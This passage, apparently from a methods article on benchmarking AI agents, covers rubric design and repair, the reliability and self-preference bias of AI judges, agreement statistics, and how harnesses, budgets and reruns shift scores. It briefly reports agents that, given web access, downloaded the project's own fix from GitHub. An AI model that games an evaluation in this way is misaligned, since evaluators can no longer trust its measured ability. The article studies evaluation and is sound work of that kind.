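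$$S_{\text{branch}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c S_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

If price has weight 3 and reliability has weight 2, price makes up 60% of the total however many criteria it contains. If price has ten equally weighted criteria and reliability has two, each price criterion is worth 6% of the total and each reliability criterion is worth 20%.

*PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce published AI research from scratch. The team validated each rubric with the original researchers, who clarified their methods and shared additional material. This helped because a paper often leaves out details that its authors consider obvious. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used part of the benchmark, describes the rubric as a weighted tree of yes-or-no criteria that an AI model applies.

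A tree also makes it easy to report branches separately. PaperBench Code-Dev, a reduced version of the benchmark, checks only whether the agent has written the right code, without running it or verifying results. This saves a lot of computing time, but an agent can score well with a program that crashes.

Another weakness of averaging, in both trees and lists, is that it treats the parts as independent. A report can earn points for a well-argued recommendation and lose only a few for the false price the argument relies on. Preventing this requires a rule that ties the recommendation's score to the accuracy of the price.

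### Criteria written for each response

*JADE* has such a rule and gives no credit for a conclusion built on a refuted claim. Researchers in Alibaba's international commerce division designed it for business research, including supplier searches. Experts first spent less than 15 working days in total writing 17 templates that describe good work on subjects such as price comparisons and safety certificates. For each request, the system selects the relevant templates, five on average, and a language model turns them into yes-or-no questions. These questions depend only on the request, so the same ones apply to every response to that request.

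The model then reads the response and writes four to ten more questions about its specific claims and reasoning. A separate agent checks the factual claims on the web. The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the evidence score, so a response with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for evidence gets 0.4.

In one example, a report advised a clothing seller to launch a coat in "Coral Pink", based on the false claim that Pantone, a company that sets color standards, had named it the color of the year for 2026. Pantone's actual choice was a white called "Cloud Dancer", so the advice got no credit. A fixed rubric would almost certainly have missed the error.

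Criteria written on the spot can also be unfair. The same case study describes a report that converted 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars to "approximately" 730 to 875 US dollars. The check found the exchange rate about 1.5% too high and gave the claim 0.015 out of 1, and the pricing argument that depended on it lost all its credit. *JADE* presents this as a success, but the error is about $11 at the lower end of the range and seems unlikely to change a coat seller's plans.

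Five experts graded 180 reports to test the method. A plain AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.667 with theirs. The correlation was 0.769 with a checklist that a language model wrote without the experts' templates, 0.844 with the templates, and 0.858 with the full method, which adds response-specific questions and web checks. These additions raised the cost from about 6 to 13 cents per report. They may be more useful than the small gain suggests, because experts can also miss a plausible false claim, and catching one they missed wouldn't raise the correlation.

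The approach is less suitable for subjects that require exact facts. On 474 medical questions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.228 with scores from doctors' own checklists. The correlation rose to 0.530 after the researchers removed the 20% of questions with the largest disagreements, but such a step is bound to raise it. Many of the removed questions required precise details, such as drug doses, which general principles do not supply.

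Agents are also harder to compare when each response gets its own questions. A vague report contains few claims that a fact-checker can refute, so the fixed questions have to require specifics. Otherwise, an agent could improve its evidence score by making fewer specific claims.

### Four defects that attempts can reveal

A rubric that looks sensible can still produce bad grades, whether an expert or a model wrote it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a method from Microsoft, defines four defects by what happens when a judge applies the rubric to several attempts.

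Their example is a request to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The first attempt uses formulas to add up each row. The second calculates the same totals but pastes them in as fixed numbers. The third uses formulas but also changes the style of a header on another sheet. The verdicts are:

| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas and restyled header |
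|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a Total column | Met | Met | Met |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | Met | Met | Met |
| No other sheet is modified | Met | Met | Depends on the judge |

The rubric is incomplete because it gives the same score to the attempts with formulas and those with pasted numbers. If someone corrects a monthly figure next week, the formulas will update, but the pasted numbers will be wrong. The user surely cares about this, but no criterion covers it.

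The criterion about other sheets is uncheckable because it doesn't say whether changing a header's style counts as a modification. A criterion can also become uncheckable when the judge lacks the evidence it needs. The submitted workbooks in the study contained formulas without their calculated results. One run of the judge mistook an old profit figure left over from the input file for the answer and gave the workbook 1.6 out of 4, while two other runs worked out the formulas and gave it full marks. Recalculating the workbooks before grading reduced the share of verdicts that changed between runs from 16.5% to 9.1%.

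Every attempt meets the first two criteria, so they don't distinguish between these attempts. That is a warning sign, but it isn't enough reason to delete a criterion. An attempt without a Total column should certainly fail, so the criterion requiring one should stay.

A criterion is unfair if it fails attempts that do what the user wanted. None of the three criteria is clearly unfair, but a careless revision could introduce this problem. To reward live totals, someone might add "each total uses the SUM function". That would fail an agent that wrote a formula adding the three monthly cells directly, which works just as well.

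A careful accountant might well ask about formulas, or about what "modified" means, before seeing any attempts, so Hasanbeig and colleagues go too far when they argue that none of these defects is visible from the rubric alone. Contrasting attempts still help, because reviewers can see in them problems they would otherwise have to anticipate.

### Repairing a rubric

RubricCraft uses AI agents to look for the defects and repair them in a loop:

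1. Several agents attempt the task, ideally with different models, harnesses and amounts of reasoning. Variety is more useful than quality, because attempts that all succeed, or all fail in the same way, reveal little about the rubric.
2. A grader decides every criterion for every attempt and cites its evidence. A high failure rate can mean that a criterion is unfair or simply that it is hard, and the evidence helps to tell which.
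3. An analyzer compares the attempts, looks for the four defects, and estimates how much each one changes the score.
4. A fixer rewords unfair criteria, adds missing ones, merges or removes redundant ones, and replaces those that a judge can't check. The total number of points stays the same.

The grader then applies the new rubric. If the grader rescores the same stored attempts, any change in scores comes from the rubric or from inconsistent judging, not from differences between attempts. The loop ends when the remaining defects are small enough or the allowed rounds run out. The evaluator then freezes the rubric so that the same criteria apply to every agent.

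Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheets, with outputs from three models. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that should have changed matched the benchmark's reference workbook. The RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, while rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, the RubricCraft rubrics failed none and the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

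The simpler rubrics were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's. They covered more of the required fixes (57% against 46%) but also contradicted more of the benchmark's requirements (14.0% against 2.6%). A long rubric can therefore be thorough and still lead a grader to mark correct work as wrong.

The advantage in this comparison came from how RubricCraft writes its first draft, so it is not evidence that the repair loop works. RubricCraft uses a more detailed prompt than the simpler method and, unlike that method, has access to the differences between the reference workbook and the original. The main run used one attempt per task, and most of the initial rubrics passed without repair. When the researchers graded one model's outputs three times, the unrepaired rubrics passed 32.7% of the wrong outputs, almost the same as the 32.1% after repair. An evaluator without a reference solution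 should not expect the same improvement.

A second experiment is a better test of the idea. It repaired the same initial rubrics using attempts from three models and changed 29 of them, including 20 for tasks where a single attempt had revealed nothing to repair. AI agents audited 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. If a repair were equally likely to help or harm, 11 or more of the 15 repairs not judged neutral would be improvements about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, especially since no human experts checked it.

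The audit also found the reference workbook wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. When three different models disagree with a rubric in the same way, the answer behind the rubric may well be wrong. But models can also share a mistake, and one of the regressions came from a repair that accepted an error all three had made. Across the repeated gradings, the rubrics repaired with varied attempts passed 40.6% of the supposedly wrong outputs, more than the unrepaired rubrics did. Some of those outputs were probably correct and the reference wrong, while others passed because of bad repairs. The figures don't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the subject should approve each change.

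The study covers only spreadsheets, the type of file on which the team developed the method. Much of a spreadsheet can be compared cell by cell with a reference, which made it possible to measure the rubrics' errors. A supplier report has no such reference. Comparing varied attempts could still show that some reports discuss ownership and others don't, but it won't reveal the omission if every agent overlooks the competitor.

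### Asking people to audit a rubric

Ye and colleagues took the more traditional approach of having people review the rubrics in Claw-Eval. Two computer science doctoral students examined the rubrics of 180 tasks that involve some judgement, along with the evidence available to the grader for each task, such as records of the agent's actions and the files it produced. They judged that the rubric matched the intended ability in 94.4% of the tasks, adequately covered the main conditions for success in 96.1%, and relied on evidence the grader actually had in 97.2%. Most of the problems they found were unclear rules for partial credit or criteria with unclear scope.

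These questions correspond fairly closely to three of the rubric defects RubricCraft describes. A rubric that doesn't match the intended ability is likely to be unfair, one with poor coverage is incomplete, and one that relies on unavailable evidence is uncheckable. Claw-Eval looked for non-discriminating rubrics earlier, by trying each task on several leading models and revising or removing the tasks that were too easy or practically impossible.

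The high percentages suggest that the rubrics have few obvious faults, but they are weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete. Claw-Eval has only 7.2 criteria per task on average, and some of its tasks concern labor law, clinical pharmacy or earthquake-resistant construction. A computer scientist may find a rubric's coverage adequate because only a pharmacist would know the missing condition. The auditors' questions also did not require them to compare attempts, and that comparison reveals the problem with the pasted totals.

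In a stronger audit, a specialist would rank several contrasting attempts before seeing the rubric's scores. For the supplier report, the purchasing manager might rank an attempt first because it warns about the competitor, while the rubric's scores place it third. The manager's explanation would show which criterion the rubric is missing.

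## How reliably people and models apply a rubric

Even a rubric with the right criteria produces wrong scores if the judge misapplies it. Suppose the purchasing manager adds the criterion "warns the client if a recommended supplier is a competitor". The judge still has to find that warning in a long report, or notice that it's missing.

### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, an AI judge receives the task, the agent's finished work and one criterion, and returns yes or no with a short reason. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this format for research reports. For coding tasks, the judge received a full record of the agent's messages, commands and the results. These records averaged 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 7,100 for the reports.

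A judge can also be an agent. In *SecRespond*, a benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), agents investigate hacked servers and write reports. Agent judges open these reports from a command line. For each problem on a checklist, they give up to three points for detecting it and up to two for the plan to fix it.

Software then has to read the verdict, and this step can also fail. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that one provider's bulk-processing service ignored the required output format in all 20 test requests, although the same setting worked for ordinary requests. Peng and colleagues assign a random label to any verdict they can't read. That is acceptable in a test of judges, where it lowers the judge's score, but in a benchmark it would raise or lower an agent's score by chance.

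### Errors that judges make

Judges often mark a criterion as met when an attempt only partly meets it. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid this and forbid mentioning the rule. The agent refuses but cites the rule. The criterion requires that the agent avoid revealing its hidden instructions, and the judge marks it as met because the agent kept the key secret.

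Judges can also make the opposite error and add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. But on research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and often accepted partial reasoning. A judge that is strict on one kind of work may therefore not be strict on another.

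Judges sometimes reach verdicts without evidence. An agent may write that it will run the tests but never run them, and a careless judge may take the plan as proof that it did. AI judges need to be told, as Peng and colleagues told their human annotators, to check both the command and its result, and not to pass a criterion merely because they saw no violation.

A judge model's verdict can contradict its own explanation. Han and Kim tested a criterion that a response fails if it asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a response asked for more information and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict but returned only a score, so nobody could tell why. Negatively phrased criteria are worth testing this way before use.

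The same change to a judge's instructions can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. When Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only when the response met it explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B became 11.8 points more accurate on coding tasks and Kimi K2.6 became 9.2 points less accurate. The exact figures are uncertain because these tests used only a fifth of the data. Asking about several criteria at once saves money but can reduce accuracy. With four or five coding criteria per request, all six models tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

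Order matters most when a judge chooses between two attempts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes earlier findings that swapping the order of the answers can change the choice, and that judges tend to favor longer text. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the order effect. Length bias is harder to deal with because a longer report may meet more criteria. A simple check is to add a paragraph that only repeats earlier points and see whether any verdict changes.

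### Favor for a judge's own model family

A judge that passes much of its own work might be biased, generally lenient, or simply good at the task. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by looking only at criteria that an attempt really failed. Their measure is

$$R=\frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own work}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work}}$$

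A ratio of 1 means no favoritism. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of other models' failed outputs, the ratio is 1.5.

The team used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, because a program can check whether each solution passes each test. Most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also 97% accurate overall, so its high ratio probably reflects giving very few false passes to other models as well as too many to itself. Its ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and 0 in the easiest. Some mistakes being harder to judge therefore explains only part of the effect.

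On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general strictness would predict. The small Gemma 3 4B model scored its own nearly 11 points higher, while the Llama models showed no strong favoritism. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five models.

Hiding the name of the agent's model is sensible but does little to reduce bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced favoritism but did not eliminate it.

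In SecRespond, no judge scored models from its own family noticeably higher. But Wang and colleagues compared each judge with the average of all three judges, including itself, which makes any favoritism look a third smaller than it would against the average of the other two. Judges from different companies may also share a preference, which comparing them would not reveal. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that researchers need to account for answer quality before calling a preference a bias.

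### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of criteria on which two judges agree, but this can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose judges A and B grade 100 criteria:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 83 | 7 |
| A fails | 7 | 3 |

Each judge passes 90 of the 100 criteria, and the two agree on 86. If each had passed 90% at random, they would both pass a criterion 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time.

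Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.86-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa is low here because B failed only three of the ten criteria that A failed. If each judge had passed half of the criteria, 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Kappa therefore depends on the pass rates as well as on how often the judges agree, so evaluators should publish the raw agreement and the pass rates beside it.

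For scores with several levels, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Accuracy can also mislead when a judge is compared with correct answers. In the coding part of RuVerBench, the dataset that Peng and colleagues built, attempts meet 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that marked every criterion as met would be useless but still right 83% of the time. The team therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. That judge would score 100% on met criteria and 0% on unmet ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

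### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

A reliable judge should give the same verdict each time it grades the same attempt. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this for SWE Atlas by having Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about code five times each. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Other judges were less consistent in Han and Kim's study, where GPT-6 Luna's scores for news summaries differed between two runs 25% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores ran from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for small differences than a yes-or-no verdict.

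Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote reduces this noise. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A judge can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by passing every attempt.

On 1,306 SWE Atlas verdicts, agreement between pairs of leading models ranged from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84. In SecRespond, pairs of judges gave exactly the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and most of the disagreement came from one judge being stricter with every agent. A consistently stricter judge lowers the scores but mostly preserves the ranking of agents.

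Only a comparison with people who know the subject can show whether the judges are right. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with human graders on 200 verdicts. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge. The agreement is strong, but 0.88 is probably slightly too high because the team chose the best of the three models on the same sample. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also produced the graded work, so each was partly grading its own output.

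For SecRespond, a security expert graded 60 checkpoints, using ten attempts for each, without seeing the AI judges' scores. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter. Their scores differed by at most one point for 98% of the checkpoints, but one point is half of the two-point scale for planning. The average difference of 0.15 points is better evidence that the judges did well. Because the study used only one expert, it can't show how much a second expert would have disagreed.

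RuVerBench is the broadest of these tests. It has 2,458 criteria with human verdicts, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every criterion independently, and the researchers rechecked each disagreement. The best of 18 models reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research and 89.4% on coding:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
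| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models from the first half of 2026 did about as well as the annotators, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers removed ambiguous and unverifiable criteria, so judges will probably make more mistakes with an ordinary rubric.

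The three leading models (Gemini, GPT and Claude) also made mostly different mistakes, with only 16% overlap on research and 21% on coding. This is a good reason to use judges from several companies.

Small error rates add up when an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of met criteria as unmet, and its errors are independent, an attempt that meets all ten criteria in a rubric passes only $0.97^{10}\approx74\%$ of the time.

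### When judges agree with each other but not with people

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, so an evaluator might rewrite it until the judges agree. This approach is attractive because it needs no human labels. Han and Kim tested it in October 2026.

Han and Kim split existing rubrics into smaller criteria and had five judges apply them to a sample of texts. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement, using the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way. The judges then graded new texts with each version of the criteria, and Han and Kim compared the grades with existing human ratings. The texts were 400 news summaries, 1,000 medical conversations and 360 replies in everyday dialogue.

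On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among judges from 0.577 to 0.646 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other criteria produced almost no gain. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two judges. The correlation with expert ratings showed no detectable change, going from 0.501 to 0.494 (interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021).

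The other two datasets showed no clear effect on either measure. In all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the other criteria. Those differences could be due to chance, but they don't support using agreement among judges as the goal.

This is probably because an editor can make a criterion clear without knowing what the experts meant by it. For example, if judges disagree about whether a supplier report "describes the main risks", an editor might rewrite the criterion to require at least two risks. Judges could apply that consistently, but the purchasing manager may have meant the one risk that could ruin the contract. Disagreement is still useful for finding unclear criteria, but someone who knows the intended meaning should clarify them.

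The study didn't include agent tasks, and the editor was from the same model family as three of the judges. The editor also changed only five of the 34 medical criteria, which left little room for an effect on the medical results. The result for summaries is still a clear example of agreement rising without an increase in accuracy.

### Five methods of automatic grading

Evaluators can also try to improve a judge by giving it a more elaborate procedure. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five grading methods on work that experts had already scored: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of agents trying to order DNA.

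The first and simplest method gives the judge the original rubric and asks for a score in one request. In the second, called metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before scoring. The third checks a list of required items one at a time and adds up the results. The fourth has a model split the rubric into subcriteria, then sets their weights using artificial examples. The fifth uses a program called DSPy to search for better instructions, also using artificial examples.

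The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Lower is better, and a dash marks a combination that the researchers didn't run.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, one request | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
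| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Automatic search | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The original rubric did best or nearly best in every column. The differences on biology and among the first three essay results are too small to mean much. RAND's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is measured against weaker baseline judges, not against the other four methods.

These results seem to conflict with the advice to judge each criterion separately, but the experiment didn't test a rubric that experts wrote as separate criteria. A model generated the subcriteria, which replaced a scale on which experts had given an overall score. Checking one item at a time is closer to such a test. It was slightly worse for GPT-4.1 on biology but much better for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. A weaker judge may have more trouble applying a long list of items at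 once.

The study used older models and excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A current judge might handle the elaborate methods better. It is still sensible to start with the original rubric and add steps only if they bring the scores closer to the experts'.

### Why people also make mistakes

Human verdicts can be wrong. The two groups of RuVerBench annotators agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808, even after the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria. Against the final labels, the hired group had a balanced accuracy of 94.8% on coding and the researchers' internal group had 86.2%. These accuracy figures may be too high, because the researchers rechecked only disagreements, so any mistake that both groups made stayed in the final labels.

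Agent records are tiring to read. Some records in RuVerBench had 180 turns, and the evidence for one criterion could be in several places. Labelling the whole dataset took about 500 hours. A person who reads quickly may miss a failed command that a model would find.

Expertise also matters, and people without it can grade less accurately than a model. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants grade essays and three research assistants with little biology training grade biology answers. Their average error was 15.9% for essays and 18.7% for biology, compared with 13.4% and 12.0% for GPT-4.1 using the original rubric. After allowing for differences between graders, the gap was statistically significant for essays but not for biology. Three graders per subject is also a very small sample. Even experts can disagree with each other, as the two NeurIPS committees did.

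### How to validate a judge

An easy first step is to test the judge on obvious cases. Han and Kim wrote 30 artificial examples, half clearly good and half clearly bad, which were enough to expose the reversed verdict on follow-up questions. For the supplier rubric, the evaluator could write one report with a prominent warning about the competitor and another without it.

The main check needs a sample of real attempts from different agents, tasks and levels of quality. At least two experts should grade each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's verdicts or the agent's name. They then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label. The evaluator should keep the original verdicts, because how often the experts first agreed shows how much agreement to reasonably expect from the judge.

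The evaluator should then compare the judge with the experts on each criterion. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose experts decide that attempts meet a criterion 160 times and fail it 40 times:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 152 | 8 |
| Experts fail | 10 | 30 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 182 of 200 verdicts (91%), and kappa is about 0.71. Its false-failure rate is 5% (8/160), but its false-pass rate is 25% (10/40). A false-pass rate that high might be acceptable for a criterion about layout, but it would be unacceptable for one about whether the agent paid the right supplier.

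These errors also make agents look more alike. If the true pass rate is $t$, the false-pass rate is $a$ and the false-failure rate is $b$, the expected measured rate is

$$m=a+(1-a-b)\,t$$

With $a=0.25$ and $b=0.05$, an agent that truly meets the criterion 60% of the time scores 67%, and one that meets it 70% of the time scores 74%, so the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both agents. A judge that is more lenient towards agents from its own model family can reverse their order, so the evaluator should also compare the judge's error rates across agents.

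The sample needs enough failed attempts to measure how often the judge wrongly passes them. If a judge correctly rejects all ten failed attempts in a sample, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). For a rare but serious fault, the evaluator may have to seek out attempts that contain it or create some.

When the judge and the experts disagree, the evaluator should find out why, since the judge, the experts or the criterion's wording may be at fault. If the evaluator then changes the judge's instructions, the next check should use new attempts, because the new instructions may work only on the attempts that prompted them.

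Finally, the evaluator should keep the judge's exact version, instructions, settings and output format fixed. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend comparing agents only under the same judge version. Before a provider withdraws that version, the evaluator can have the old and new judges grade the same stored attempts. The evaluator can also repeat the comparison with experts and regrade the earlier agents with the new judge so that their scores remain comparable.

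## How tools, time limits and repeated runs change a score

A frozen rubric and a fixed judge give the same attempt the same grade, but a model may produce a different attempt on the next run. Each attempt depends partly on the harness, the time and memory available, and chance. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, harness, environment and budget.

### Harnesses and tools

Changing the harness can matter as much as upgrading the model. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of agents on early-stage drug research, Claude Opus models scored 4.4 points higher in a harness called Pi than in Claude Code (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8). Upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 within Pi added 4.6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard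 harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Many such comparisons use one run per harness, so part of the gap may be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this by also rerunning each model with nothing changed. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun. No harness was consistently best. Switching model changed the outcome of 26% of tasks.

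Some pairings of model and harness did make a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on 445 easier tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest. The Qwen deficit probably came from a limit on the length of a single reply. OpenCode lost 33 trials because, unlike Claude Code, it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the limit. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found, on scientific tasks, that the better harness depends on the model, so a harness comparison on one model is weak evidence about another.

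The tools in a harness can change which ability a task tests. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents downloaded the project's own fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. With web access, the tasks largely tested whether an agent could find the answer online. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### Time and token budgets

Buchanan and colleagues measured how much speed contributes to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of a set of 89 command-line tasks. At the standard time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times the standard closed most of that gap, and it reduced the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed, which matters much less when the agent works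 overnight than when a customer is waiting.

At the standard limits, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, but these harnesses ran different models, so the harness may not explain the difference. The grader checks whatever the agent has left behind, so a trial that times out can still pass, and 11.8% of them did. Even with extra time, small Qwen models stopped improving well short of a full score.

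A time limit can change which tasks an agent seems to be good at. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new versions of existing benchmark tasks at a suitable difficulty. Kimi K3 did best on tasks from AutomationBench when it had 45 minutes, but on tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science when it had 180. This is probably because an agent can only learn how hard its draft is by running another model on it, and testing and adjusting the draft takes time.

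Evaluators can also limit tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
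| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, and gains varied widely between models. The small gain on Terminal-Bench is consistent with the time-limit experiment, because Terminal-Bench's starting budget was already generous. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate their progress.

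### Memory and infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or other resources.

Two effects contributed to this gain. Allowing up to three times the recommended resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed, because most of the interrupted trials would have failed anyway. When the limit was raised further, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory was now making the tasks easier. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing large software packages, which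 used up the memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

How an evaluator counts crashed trials also changes the score. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of trials from their analysis of failures because of infrastructure errors. Suppose 100 trials produce 50 passes, 23 failures and 27 crashes. The score is 50% if crashes count as failures and 68% if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out is fair only if crashes are unrelated to the agent and the difficulty of the task. For example, an agent that crashes its environment by using too much memory has arguably failed.

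### Success once or every time

An agent's score can change between runs even when the settings stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. For a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its next token, but scores still varied when it was set to zero.

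In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Results on open-ended work can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one model on the same office workflow scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1.

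Repeated trials allow two further measures. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its trials are independent, then over $k$ trials

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ trials, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all $k$. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent trial has a pass@5 of 99.97% but a pass^5 of only 33%.

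A benchmark average is not enough to calculate either measure. In the earlier example, both agents average 50%. The agent that always solves the same tasks gets 50% on both measures, while the agent that solves every task half the time gets 97% for at least one success in five trials and 3% for five out of five. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the model DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five trials and 15.5% every time. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task in every trial, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%.

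Evaluators should therefore estimate each measure task by task and then average. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ trials at a task, the estimates are

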